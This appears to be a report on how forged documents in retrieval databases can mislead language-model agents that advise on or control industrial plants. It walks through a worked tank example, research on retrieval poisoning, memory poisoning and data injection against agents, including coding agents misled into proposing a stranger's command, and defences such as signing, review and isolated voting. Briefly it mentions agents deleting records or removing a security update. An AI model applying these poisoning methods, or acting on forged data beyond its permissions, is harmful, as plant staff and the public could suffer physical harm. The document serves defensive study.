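# Poisoned retrieval data and privileged AI agents in industrial control systems

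## Industrial control systems and the agents connected to them

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of sensors, controllers, networks and software that runs a physical process, such as a water works or a power station. It is one kind of operational technology (OT), which is computing that monitors or changes physical equipment, as opposed to office IT. Until recently, these systems made little use of documents such as manuals, supplier notices and inspection reports. A controller read a sensor and moved a valve, while a person read the documents and decided whether anything in the plant should change.

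Language models have begun to change that arrangement. Operators use them to search plant records, and manufacturers sell agents, which are language models that choose and carry out actions through software tools. If one program reads the documents and another can act on the plant, a false document may cause a machine to move without anyone having checked the document. Security researchers use the term "retrieval poisoning" for planting such a document. A privileged agent is one whose tools can change the plant, its controllers or its safety settings. Whether the document can affect the machine depends on how both the plant and the software work, and most people who understand one do not understand the other.

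### The control loop and the equipment around it

An operator might want to keep a 100-cubic-metre water tank 80% full. A sensor measures the level, and a controller compares the reading with its setpoint, the target value, and switches a pump on or off. While the pump runs, the tank gains a net 2 cubic metres a minute, so the level rises one percentage point every 30 seconds. The controller stops the pump at 80% and restarts it when the level has dropped a little.

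This is a control loop. NIST, the US standards institute, sets out the general form in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023): a sensor sends measurements to a controller, which works out a response from its control algorithm and setpoints and sends it to an actuator, such as a valve, a breaker or a motor. The controller acts on the error

e = r − y

where r is the setpoint and y the measurement. The tank's controller needs only the sign of e. Many valves and heaters need finer treatment, and their controllers add together three terms, one proportional to e, one to its accumulated sum over time and one to its rate of change. Neither sort of controller has any access to the true level. If y is wrong, or if r is wrong, the controller will drive the tank to the wrong place, and by its own arithmetic the error there will be zero.

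In most plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeatedly reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its actuators. Small installations may have little more than that. Larger ones add supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software, which operators use to monitor the plant and send it commands. A server at a control centre polls the controllers at fixed intervals (every five or sixty seconds in NIST's examples), displays the data and can send the controllers new setpoints. Water networks, pipelines and electricity grids use SCADA because their equipment is spread over a wide area. A refinery or power station more often has a distributed control system, which does a similar job within a single site.

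Operators and engineers use screens called human-machine interfaces to monitor the state of the process, change setpoints and adjust control algorithms. A database called a historian stores past process data, including sensor readings, for trend charts and reports.

Control loops can be nested, so that one loop supplies the setpoint for another, and NIST gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. A language model may need several seconds to compose an answer, which is too slow for the fast inner loops. But a model that writes setpoints takes the place of an outer loop, so it doesn't need to be that fast. The PLC carries out each new setpoint promptly and exactly, whether or not it makes sense, unless an engineer has programmed limits into the PLC.

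A process that could injure people or wreck equipment may also have a safety instrumented system (SIS). The SIS has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and its only task is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a predetermined threshold. According to NIST, these systems are typically used in chemical, refinery and nuclear processes. Engineers traditionally kept them physically and logically separate from the ordinary controls, so that a failure in the controls could not disable them. Some newer products combine the two and let them exchange data.

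Office computing practices often work poorly on this equipment. A plant that runs continuously cannot restart a controller at will, so its owner may have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead to install an update. Older devices often lack encryption, password protection or error logging, and may not have enough computing power to support them. Such a controller may well accept a new setpoint from any machine that can reach it, so its security depends heavily on which machines have access.

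### The Purdue levels

Engineers usually describe that reach with the Purdue model, a scheme from Purdue University that sorts a company's computing into levels by distance from the physical process. The table below lists typical uses of AI at each level. It follows CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

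| Level | What sits there | Typical uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, distributed control systems, operator screens | Predictive models that pick up early signs of equipment faults |
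| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians, systems that manage production | Maintenance forecasts; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate IT | Language models and agents for business processes; joint analysis of OT and IT data |

Machine learning is not new near the physical process. The models at Levels 0 to 3 are mostly predictive, taking in numbers and producing a number or a category. According to CISA, language models are typically found at Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

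NIST advises firewall rules that permit connections only between adjacent levels, so that a Level 4 device cannot connect directly to anything at Level 2 or below. This layered model was made for devices that each have a place on the network. An agent is harder to place because its AI model may run on an office server while one tool searches supplier correspondence at Level 4 and another passes requests to a Level 3 program that has a legitimate connection to the SCADA server. Each of these connections can comply with the firewall rules.

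### Safety and security

Plant engineers and computer security staff mean different things by protection. Functional safety concerns whether the systems meant to prevent injury, damage or a release to the environment work correctly when needed. Cybersecurity concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and of the systems that hold it. Like CISA, this report uses "safety" on its own only for protection against physical harm.

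Safety and security can fail separately in a plant. An intruder who copies every drawing in the archive has breached security, but the relief valves still open at the right pressure. A valve that seizes in a plant with a perfectly isolated network is a safety problem but not a security failure. The two disciplines also analyze failure differently. Safety engineers have traditionally estimated how often parts fail, and two pumps that fail independently will seldom fail together, but an attacker can make both fail at once. NIST similarly notes that the redundancy built into SCADA systems may not be enough against a malicious attack.

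Safety and security sometimes conflict. Locking a user out after several wrong passwords is sensible on an office account but could be disastrous on the screen an operator needs to stop a runaway process. NIST considers a security measure that impairs safety unacceptable. A forged document is a problem for both security and safety, because it is a breach of integrity in an ordinary filing system that no safety engineer would think to inspect, and its worst consequence may be physical.

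### Models, tools and retrieval databases

A language model takes in text and produces text. Developers usually build some randomness into the output, as CISA notes, so the same input can produce different answers. A PLC program, by contrast, does the same thing every time for the same inputs and internal state, and engineers rely on this when they test it.

The model becomes an agent when the software around it gives it tools. A tool is a function, such as one that searches the maintenance records, reads a tank level or writes a setpoint. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the inputs it needs. To use a tool, the model produces structured text that names it and fills in the inputs. The software, not the model, then runs the function and adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces its next step. The cycle repeats until the model gives a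 final answer or the software stops the cycle.

An agent's access rights are those of its tools. A model with only a search tool cannot change anything in the plant. If the same model has a setpoint tool that logs in to the SCADA server with an account allowed to change any setpoint in the plant, the agent can change any of them too, even if its owner intended it for a narrow job.

Many products now connect tools to models through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. A developer writes a small server program that provides access to a data source or a machine. When an AI application connects, the server sends it a list of available tools, with their descriptions and input formats. The application passes the list to the model, forwards the model's requests to the server and returns the results. Without a common format, connecting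 ten applications to twenty data sources could require two hundred separate connectors. With the protocol, it requires thirty pieces of software, one for each application and data source. This also makes it easy to give an agent another tool, including one that reaches plant equipment. The protocol does not determine whether a request to change a particular setpoint is sensible.

A retrieval database is a searchable store of documents or records from which software copies passages into a model's input. Companies use one because a general model has never seen their procedures, and because a passage with a citation is easier to check than an answer from the model's training. The usual design relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Latitude Media's *PG&E deploys nation's first generative AI model for nuclear at Diablo Canyon* reports that the startup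 Atomic Canyon trained its embedding models on 53 million pages of public documents from the US nuclear regulator. Software computes an embedding d for every passage in the store and an embedding q for each question, and ranks the passages by a measure of closeness, commonly

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

which is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, treated as arrows. The software then copies the top few passages into the model's input next to the question, and the model writes its answer from the whole. Engineers call the procedure retrieval-augmented generation.

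The formula gives a higher score to passages about the right subject, regardless of whether they are true or who wrote them. A designer can add separate checks for accuracy and authorship.

### Where plants use language models in 2026

The main practical difference between these systems is where their output can go. Some only read, finding and summarising material for a person. Some advise by recommending an action. Others write, and what they write to matters a good deal.

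Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power station on the Californian coast, is an unusually well-documented example of AI being used to read documents. Its operator, PG&E, describes the software, Atomic Canyon's Neutron Enterprise, as a document search and retrieval tool. In The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025), PG&E's Maureen Zawalick said staff spend about 15,000 hours a year searching records and procedures, and called the tool a "copilot", not a "decision-maker". The plant installed it on eight Nvidia processors without cloud access so that internal documents would stay on site. Staff began with public regulatory records and planned to add the station's own instructions and reports later in 2025. According to Business Insider (2026), all 1,300 workers could use the tool by autumn 2025.

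Atomic Canyon's founder, Trey Lauderdale, told The Markup that the risk was low, because a worker who does not find something can go back to the old way of searching. That is true when a search finds nothing, but not when it returns a false document, because the worker then has an answer and no reason to keep looking. The documents retrieved can also inform work on the station's machinery. One of Zawalick's examples for Business Insider was an investigation into a safety valve, for which the station would once have assembled a team of twelve to retrieve the information.

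In August 2026, Atomic Canyon (2026) announced a related product, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, for commercial nuclear plants across North America that belong to three industry bodies. It answers questions with citations to the source records and searches reports of past operating experience. A troubleshooting module that will guide staff through technical questions is still in development, with a pilot planned for later in the year. The module would move the product from retrieving records towards giving advice. Nobody has announced plans to connect the product to plant controls.

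Manufacturers of automation equipment have gone further. Siemens sells the Eigen Engineering Agent, which works inside TIA Portal, the program engineers use to configure Siemens controllers. The agent reads a project's data structures and parameters, writes PLC code, lays out operator screens and configures devices. It then tests its output against the project's requirements and revises it until it is ready for an engineer to review. More than 100 companies in 19 countries took part in the pilot. The PLC code will later run a machine, but the agent writes it to project files, and Siemens describes no step in which the agent itself loads a program into a running controller. An engineer reviews the code before it reaches the machine, and the value of that review depends on how closely a busy engineer reads code that already works. Siemens's own productivity figures, such as work done two to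 five times faster, do not show how closely engineers read the code.

Other Siemens products are closer to advisory tools. At the company's Bad Neustadt site, a production copilot turns scattered factory data into what Siemens calls actionable insights, and in January 2026 the company unveiled nine more products it calls industrial copilots (Siemens, 2026). In May 2025, Siemens announced the design most relevant to the rest of this report. *Siemens introduces AI agents for industrial automation* (Plant Automation Technology, 2025) describes an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to a set of specialised agents, which carry out whole processes "without human intervention". This description also comes from the manufacturer and may overstate what the product can do, but it shows that at least one large supplier regards agents that take their work from other agents as a selling point.

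X-GridAgent, a further type of agent, comes from research on electricity grids. It lets a user ask in ordinary language for a steady-state analysis of a power grid, which calculates voltages and power flows once the grid has settled. *GridStratLLM* (Kellerer and Hagenmeyer, 2026) describes it as working on structured grid data through a hybrid retrieval system. An engineer could take its results as advice, but the description does not mention any ability to operate switches.

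None of these systems writes to a running plant, according to their makers and users. This is limited evidence, because companies publicise what they are proud of and a handful of announcements cannot establish what every plant has connected. Agents can also gain access informally. *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT*, an opinion piece in Manufacturing Business Technology, grants that most plants have not formally deployed agents in OT, but points out that an agent on an engineer's laptop works with that engineer's permissions. If the engineer has a remote session open to a SCADA dashboard, the agent in effect has one too. In the article's two invented examples, one agent deletes archived production records to free disk space and another recommends removing a security update to restore a connection. The mechanism they illustrate is ordinary, however, and does not require a purchase that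 a plant's management would notice.

### A tank with three agents

Suppose the operator of the 100 cubic metre tank adds three agents. No plant described in published work has exactly this arrangement. It combines functions that exist separately and adds a tool that can write to the controls. The numbers are small enough to follow by hand.

A document agent receives notices from equipment suppliers and files them in a retrieval database. It has no access to the tank. An advisory agent searches that database, reads the tank's current level and recommends setpoints, but cannot change them. The control agent, the only privileged agent of the three, can write setpoints to the tank's controller. It takes the advisory agent's recommendations as input and never reads the supplier notices.

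Normally, the setpoint is 80%, the tank's level sensor is accurate, and the pump starts and stops as it did before anyone installed an agent. Then someone posing as the sensor's supplier sends a notice, and the document agent files it with the other documents. The notice's only technical claim is that the sensor reads 20 points too high.

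## How false documents enter a retrieval database and mislead an agent

The forged notice about the tank's level sensor is now in the retrieval database, but it can affect the tank only if the retrieval software selects it for the advisory agent and the agent's model then bases an answer on it. Both depend on ordinary software steps.

### From a file to the model's input

The first step is ingestion, in which a program collects files from an inbox, a shared folder or a supplier's website, extracts their text and stores it with details such as the file name, date and sender. The extracted text can differ from what a person sees in the original file. The program copies white lettering on a white page, which a person can't see, and a table of limits may lose its column headings.

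The program then splits the text into passages, since a 300-page manual is too long to include with every question. A passage can lose context given elsewhere in the manual. For example, if page 2 limits the manual to one version of a sensor, a passage from page 90 will not include that restriction or the supplier's name unless the software attaches them.

Before anyone asks a question, an embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, or vector, and the software stores the vectors in an index. When a question arrives, the software ranks the passages by their similarity to it and copies the top k into the language model's input. Researchers commonly set k to five or ten.

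Suppose the advisory agent searches for the accuracy of the tank's level sensor, and k is 2. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two to keep the arithmetic simple. The query's vector is (1, 0), and the database holds three passages about the sensor.

| Passage | Vector | Similarity to the question | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged notice | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | Yes |
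| Genuine manual | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | Yes |
| Shift-log entry | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | No |

Every vector here has length 1, so the cosine similarity is the sum of the products. For the manual, that is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. The software retrieves the forged notice and the manual, but not the log entry.

Suppose the log entry records that a technician measured the level by hand on Monday and found that it matched the sensor. Without the forgery, this entry would have ranked second and reached the model. The forgery therefore adds a false claim and displaces the best evidence against it. The model now receives a manual that gives the sensor's accuracy in general terms and a more specific notice that this sensor reads 20 points too high. If the notice were true, a reading of 80% would mean the tank was only 60% full, so the advisory agent has a reason to recommend a higher setpoint, which the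 control agent may then write to the controller.

### What a forgery has to achieve

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out the two conditions that a forged passage must meet. Write D for the genuine database, Γ for the forged passages added to it, Q for the question and R for the answer that the attacker wants. The retrieval condition is that the forged passage P is among the top k results:

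P ∈ top-k(Q, D ∪ Γ)

The generation condition is that the model gives the attacker's answer when it has the forged passage as context:

LLM(Q, P) = R

The conditions can conflict. A passage that merely repeats the question will rank very high, but it contains no answer for the model to use. The researchers therefore built each forgery from two parts, one that resembled the question and one that supported the false answer.

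They also tested the two parts separately on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Passages that only repeated the question always reached the model but produced the attacker's intended answer for 3% of questions. Passages with only the false claim made up about half of the retrieved passages and succeeded 69% of the time. Passages with both parts succeeded 97% of the time.

The full experiment used 100 questions from each of three question sets, with databases of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million genuine passages. For each question, the researchers used GPT-4 to generate a wrong answer and added five forged passages supporting it. They assumed that the attacker could not read the database or query the answering model. In the harder version, the attacker also did not know which embedding model the system used. With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, the attack succeeded on 97%, 99% and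 91% of the questions in the three sets. Without an attack, the same system answered 70% to 83% of them correctly.

Five false passages can mislead an agent even in a database of millions, because they compete only for places among the top results. The software in this experiment retrieved five passages per question, so the false ones filled almost all the places. When the researchers retrieved more than five, genuine passages were included and the attack's success rate fell. The rate was also lower, at 72%, 58% and 52%, against an agent that searched the database in several steps before answering. This may be because such an agent writes its own search terms, which the attacker did not anticipate.

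In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) studied attacks that cause wrong actions rather than wrong answers. They targeted a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health-records agent, all of which looked up past examples before acting. The researchers planted a few false examples in each agent's store, together with a short trigger phrase optimised so that any request containing it would retrieve those examples. Requests without the phrase worked almost as well as before, with accuracy falling by an average of 0.74 percentage points, so routine use would not have exposed the attack.

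Every retrieved example was a planted one in an average of 81.2% of tests, but the attack achieved its intended final effect, such as a collision for the driving agent, in 62.6%. The paper's abstract gives a success rate above 80%, which matches the retrieval figure rather than the rate for the final effect. An attacker targeting a plant faces a further obstacle, because the trigger phrase has to appear in a request that somebody else writes.

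The health-records agent came with a store of only four examples, and nearly every attack the researchers tried against it succeeded, so they enlarged the store to 700 examples to make the test harder. The result with the small store is relevant to industry because a plant may hold a million documents and still have only three passages about a particular level sensor.

### One forged passage among several genuine ones

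Both experiments used models that are now several generations old, and in both, most of the text the model read came from the attacker. Later research has focused on forgeries that must compete with genuine passages, as in the tank example.

Studies disagree about how many forged passages an attacker needs. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that attacks such as PoisonedRAG work only when the retrieved passages include more forged ones than ones with the correct answer, and proposes an attack designed to need fewer. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) disputes the claim that a single forged passage can usually control the answer. It finds well-built retrieval systems "far more robust than previously suggested", and considers attacks that need a majority of the retrieved passages impractical because they require planting and maintaining so many.

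How much an attacker must write depends on the subject. Outnumbering the encyclopaedia articles on a famous person would take many false documents, but two false notices may be enough to outnumber the genuine passages about one sensor in one plant.

Attacks with a single document have also improved. *DenialRAG* (2026) tests a forged passage that mentions the correct answer and denies it, so that the model finds the conflict already resolved. Removing the parts of the attack one by one showed that this explicit denial was central to its success. The risk varied with the answering model, the attack and the defence, and a defence that reduced one kind of attack could leave another working. Genuine supplier notices often have the same form, because they announce that an earlier value was wrong. A plant that filtered out every passage contradicting the manual would therefore lose recalls and corrections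 as well.

*ToxicRAG* (2026) compares single-document attacks across twelve combinations of question set and answering model. Its own attack had the highest success rate in eleven and tied for the highest in the twelfth, with leads of up to 11 percentage points. These figures come from single runs, and the paper claims no statistical significance for them. Rival attacks often placed their passages higher in the search results but still succeeded less often. A passage's content therefore matters separately from its rank, and an operator who checks only whether suspicious documents are being retrieved would misjudge the risk.

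### A test on a network-defence assistant

The experiment closest to an industrial setting involves an assistant that helps defend connected devices against attacks. Ikbarieh, Aryal and Gupta (2025), in *RAG-targeted Adversarial Attack on LLM-based Threat Detection and Mitigation Framework*, started from an existing two-stage design. First, a conventional classifier examines network traffic and identifies the type of attack, such as port scanning. The software then retrieves a description of that attack and the specifications of the device that has to respond, and ChatGPT-5 Thinking writes an analysis and recommends countermeasures.

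The researchers corrupted the stored attack descriptions. They first trained a small language model to recognise 18 kinds of attack from their descriptions, which it did with 97% accuracy. A program then swapped individual words in each description for near-synonyms until the small model classified it as a different attack. The altered descriptions replaced the originals in the retrieval database. The researchers hoped that wording that caused the small model to misclassify an attack would also mislead the large one. They did not plant a false claim or try to produce a particular answer.

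The test covered 28 attack classes from two public datasets, one of them from a testbed that included industrial controllers. Eight other language models and the researchers scored the answers out of 10 for analysis, countermeasures, technical depth and clarity.

| Dataset | Scored by | Original descriptions | Altered descriptions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoTset | Language models | 9.85 | 9.23 | 0.62 |
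| Edge-IIoTset | Researchers | 9.73 | 8.69 | 1.04 |
| CICIoT2023 | Language models | 9.69 | 8.62 | 1.07 |
| CICIoT2023 | Researchers | 9.67 | 8.43 | 1.24 |

Ikbarieh and colleagues call the damage "measurable, albeit limited". In their port-scanning example, changing five words lowered the researchers' score for the answer from 10 to 8. Nothing in the answer after the attack would have harmed the device. It still recommended firewall rules and intrusion prevention, but it left out some of the configuration text an engineer would need and a tool made specifically for detecting port scans.

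The design may understate what a determined attacker could do, because the model's input still included the correct name of the attack from the classifier. A model given the words "port scanning" can recall a good deal about the attack from its training. The scores could also overstate the effect slightly, because the researchers scored their own experiment and did not have the model answer twice from the original descriptions to measure how much its answers vary anyway. Still, all eight judging models gave the altered versions lower average scores on both datasets. The result is reasonable evidence that a 2025 model tolerates muddled reference text fairly well, but it is little evidence of how the model would handle a clear, specific falsehood such as the sensor notice.

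### False facts, hidden instructions and forged labels

The sensor notice contains a claim about a piece of equipment but no instructions, and the advisory agent uses that claim in its normal work. An attacker could instead hide a sentence in the notice telling the agent to recommend a certain setpoint. That would be indirect prompt injection, in which a model reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from its user.

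Many defences target instructions in retrieved text. Developers train models to ignore these instructions, and run classifiers that search documents for sentences addressed to an AI system. Such a classifier would miss a false calibration figure, because the figure is not addressed to an AI system.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes another attack, in which the attacker's text passes for trusted information about a record. An agent usually receives structured data. The software that fetches an email, for example, supplies the sender's address, while the sender writes the body. The address is as trustworthy as the email service, but the body is not. The model receives both as one piece of text, with punctuation and labels marking where each field begins and ends. If the body imitates these markers, the model may read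 part of it as a second email from a different sender.

Their notation makes the difference exact. Let I be the user's instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's addition, which always enters through U. In an instruction injection, the model behaves as if the addition had been part of the instructions:

LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, T, U)

In an agent data injection, it behaves as if the addition had been part of the trusted data:

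LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U)

If the addition is a plain false statement, it stays in U, but the model still treats it as true. A forged label could make this more likely, for example if the sensor notice imitated the field where a plant's software records an engineer's approval.

A standard protection against such imitation in conventional software is to mark the punctuation in untrusted text so that the program reads it as ordinary characters. This does not work reliably on a language model, which interprets punctuation by likelihood and often treats an inexact or marked copy as genuine. Across six models, Choi and colleagues' attack succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of attempts on records in JSON, a common format for structured data, and in 33.3% to 100% of attempts on web-page data. Some agent defences that limited the success rate of instruction injection to between 0% and 0.7% let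 through up to 50% of data injections.

The attack also worked on three commercial coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. They mistook a stranger's comment on a public software project for one from the project's maintainer, and prepared to run the command it recommended. All three asked the user for approval first, but they described the command as the maintainer's fix, so the user had little reason to refuse. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports.

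The researchers judged that restricting what the agent can do, or tracking the origin of each piece of data with information-flow labels, can prevent the attack if the rules are detailed enough. Random identifiers that an attacker can't predict protected one web agent, ChatGPT Atlas, but they work only for some data formats. The practical lesson for a retrieval database is to keep a document's origin and approval status outside the text the model reads, and to have ordinary software enforce any rule that depends on them.

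### Who can write to a plant's stores

An attacker needs a way to get text into the database. Zou and colleagues mention public web pages and company insiders. An industrial database has more entry points, most of which serve legitimate purposes.

| Writer | What they add | How false content can get in |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Manuals, safety notices, software release notes | An impostor uses the supplier's name, or an intruder alters files on its website |
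| Contractors | Inspection reports, drawings, test results | An intruder uploads a changed report through a contractor's account |
| Shift staff | Log entries, handover notes, temporary workarounds | Someone records a guess as a finding, or an insider enters a false value |
| Devices and software | Alarm messages, event logs | A compromised device sends text of its own, or a log copies something that an outsider typed |
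| Agents | Summaries, notes, lessons from earlier tasks | An agent saves a false claim from a document or tool result |

Alarm and log entries can contain text that a person supplied, although people tend to regard them as safe because a machine produced them. When a login fails, many systems record the username the visitor entered, so anyone who can reach the login page can put text in the log.

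Agents that save their own notes create a longer-lasting problem. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes the cycle with two equations. An agent works in sessions, one task to a session. At the end of session t, the software updates the memory M from the record τ of everything that happened in the session, including the results of every tool:

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

At the start of a session, it retrieves notes c that are relevant to the user's request x:

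c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

U stands for whatever procedure writes the memory, and ρ for whatever procedure searches it. If a tool returns a false statement in session 3, the statement becomes part of τ₃ and may enter M₃, from which any later session can retrieve it. The attacker needs no access to the memory and no further access to the tool.

In the tank example, the advisory agent might save a note that the level sensor reads 20 points high. The note would probably not mention the forged notice it came from, so it would look like the agent's own finding. If an engineer deletes the forgery, the note remains, so restoring the database also means tracing everything that an agent derived from the forgery. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also treats persistence across questions and sessions as a characteristic of poisoned content. According to *When Agents Remember Too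 Much* (2026), earlier research focused on attacks like AgentPoison and had neither tested this indirect route through tool results against state-of-the-art agents nor proposed a defence against it.

### Checking the origin of a document

The impostor in the tank example succeeded because the document agent accepted a supplier's name as proof of origin. A digital signature is much harder to fake because creating a valid one requires the supplier's secret key. The supplier's software computes a hash of the document, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single character, and uses the secret key to turn the hash into a signature. The plant's software recomputes the hash and checks it against the signature with a public key that the supplier provided earlier.

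A signature covers the whole file, but the model receives only a passage. The software therefore has to check the signature before it splits the text, then record which verified file each passage came from. If it also stores a hash of each passage, it can detect later changes. Checking these hashes would have exposed the attack on the network-defence assistant, in which altered descriptions replaced the originals, as long as the attacker could not replace the hashes too.

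Signing has practical limits. A plant may depend on scanned manuals from companies that no longer exist, and staff will want those manuals in the database even if no one can sign them. An intruder who steals a supplier's key can sign any document as that supplier. A notice's signature also stays valid after the supplier withdraws the notice, so the software needs a list of current versions.

Restricting who can write to the database protects against outsiders and limits the damage from any one account. The document agent in the tank example could have permission to place notices in a holding area, but not in the store that the advisory agent searches. Shift logs could go into a separate store from approved manuals, so that the software can treat a handover note as a report of what someone saw and not as an engineering specification. These restrictions don't stop false entries by an authorised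 person or by an intruder using that person's account. A night shift that can't add a warning to the database may also work from an outdated procedure until morning.

A person can review documents in the holding area before they enter the searchable store. An engineer who knows the tank would probably question a notice claiming a 20-point error that nobody had seen, and could call the supplier on a number from the original contract. Reviewers should see the extracted text as well as the printed page, because hidden lettering shows only in the extracted text. Review is weakest when a false value is plausible, so a notice claiming a 2-point error might get through. Reviewers might also miss a false notice if it is the hundredth they read on a busy afternoon. A plant can reduce their workload by reserving careful review for documents that would change a setpoint, a calibration or an alarm limit.

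### Comparing documents with one another

Contradictions with other documents may also expose a false one. In the tank example, raising k from 2 to 3 would bring the technician's log entry back into the model's input. The model would then have a direct measurement that contradicts the notice, and could report the conflict to a person.

Automatic filters try to remove suspicious passages after retrieval, often by measuring perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model. Zou and colleagues found that perplexity could not filter out their forged passages without also discarding many genuine ones, because GPT-4 had written the false claims in normal prose. Paraphrasing the question before the search reduced the attack's success rate on Natural Questions only from 97% to 87%, and deleting exact duplicates made no difference.

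Such filters may work particularly poorly on industrial text. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) argues that how hard poisoned documents are to detect depends on the kind of documents in the database, and reports that an earlier perplexity filter had limited effect on technical material. Part numbers, abbreviations and tables of values look improbable even when they are correct. The paper also cites a comparison of 13 poisoning methods and seven defences, in which combined defences did better than single ones but still left some risk.

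Newer filters should be tested for what they remove by mistake. *GuardRAG* (2026) evaluates a filter on six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and measures separately how many poisoned passages the filter catches and how many harmless ones it discards, each as a proportion. A plant would need both figures for its own documents, because the filter might discard a harmless passage that gives a pressure limit.

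Another option is to train the system's own models to resist poisoned documents. *RAGuard* (2026) trains its retrieval model on synthetic false documents so that such documents rank lower. According to the paper, training the answering model to resist them takes a lot of computation and works less well when poisoned passages make up most of the results.

Cross-checking also requires independent documents. Three manuals that copied one supplier's table amount to one source. An attacker can also fake agreement. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) studies an attack that spreads false evidence over several different passages so that they don't look like copies. Documents that entered through separate channels offer better protection. The supplier's notice and the technician's measurement have different authors and reached the plant by different routes, so an attacker would have to corrupt both.

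### Answering from isolated passages

Ordinary retrieval gives the model all the passages at once, so one forged passage can affect how the model reads the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system, RobustRAG, that has the model answer the question separately from each passage or small group of passages. RobustRAG then combines the answers by a method that limits how much any one answer can affect the result.

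The principle is easiest to see with a multiple-choice question, where combining the answers means counting votes. Suppose the attacker controls k′ of the retrieved passages. Among the genuine passages that remain, a votes go to the leading answer and b to the runner-up. The attacker can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up, so the leading answer is certain to win if

a − b > k′

If one of ten retrieved passages is forged, nine are genuine. Suppose six of those indicate that the sensor is accurate, two indicate that it reads high and one is irrelevant. The margin among the genuine passages is 4, so the forgery cannot change the result. For the tank, only two passages are retrieved, and the manual and the forgery provide one vote each. The margin among genuine passages is then 1, which does not exceed k′, so there is no guarantee that the forgery won't change the result.

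Free-text answers are harder to count because two answers can agree in different words. One of RobustRAG's methods extracts the keywords from each passage's answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and discards keywords below a threshold. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again. In the short-answer tests, the threshold was the smaller of 3 and 0.2n, where n is the number of passages that yielded any answer. With ten such passages, a keyword had to appear in at least two answers, so a single forged passage could not introduce a new one. But with five or fewer, the threshold was 1 or less, and a keyword from one passage survived. A database with few documents on a particular sensor could easily yield five or fewer answers.

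This approach allows a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker writes, even if the attacker knows how the defence works. With one of ten passages corrupted, RobustRAG could guarantee a correct answer to 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions. The other answers might still be right, but the method could not prove it. In tests against actual attacks, including PoisonedRAG, at most 15% succeeded, compared with more than 90% in some tests of the undefended system. The guarantee shrinks as the attacker controls more passages and reaches zero at five out of ten. The attack by Chen and colleagues can exceed this limit, because their trigger phrase often filled every retrieved place with planted examples, leaving no genuine majority to protect.

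With the defense, answers took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as with ordinary retrieval. When there was no attack, accuracy mostly stayed close to the undefended system's on questions with short answers, but fell somewhat further on longer texts. The tests used GPT-3.5 and models that are small by current standards, with 100 questions from each question set, so these figures may not apply to the models a plant would install now.

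Isolation has another drawback that matters more in a plant. The tests covered only questions that a single passage can answer, while a maintenance question may need both the procedure from the manual and the latest reading from the log. Larger groups of passages would help, but each forgery would then contaminate a larger share of the answers. Voting also favours claims that appear in the most documents. If the real supplier discovers that its sensor does read 20 points high, its notice will be one passage against years of manuals and logs based on the uncorrected readings, and RobustRAG will suppress the correction as effectively as it suppresses a forgery. An urgent notice from a verified source therefore needs to reach a person without going through the vote.

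### Genuine documents that are wrong

A false document can pass all of these defences. For example, the sensor's real supplier might print a calibration table with two columns reversed. The signature would be valid, the supplier would have permission to send the file, and a reviewer who compared it with the contractor's handbook would find the same table, because the contractor copied it. If several passages repeated the error, answering from isolated passages would produce a clear majority for the wrong value. The signature may even make matters worse if engineers configure the agent to prefer signed documents over handwritten logs.

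A document written without mistakes can also mislead an agent if it doesn't match the installed equipment. A manual may describe another version of the sensor, or a drawing may have been made before a fitter moved the sensor half a metre up the tank. Both documents will pass checks on origin, so someone also has to record which equipment each document applies to and update that record whenever the equipment changes.

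The remaining check is to compare the claim with the equipment itself. A technician can measure the tank's water depth in a few minutes and settle whether the sensor reads high. In the worked example, someone had done this on Monday, and the result was in the log entry that the search ranked third.

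## What a retrieval database can reveal about a plant

A retrieval database can also expose accurate information to people who shouldn't have it. Unless a designer adds a check, the software copies the most relevant passages into the model's input regardless of who is asking. An agent that uses the database can therefore reveal to a stranger how the plant works and where its protection is weak.

### What the documents contain

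CISA lists the engineering data that plants should protect first: network diagrams, asset inventories, operating sequences, safety-related information, logic diagrams and schematics. It says this data is highly valuable to attackers and has "enduring value".

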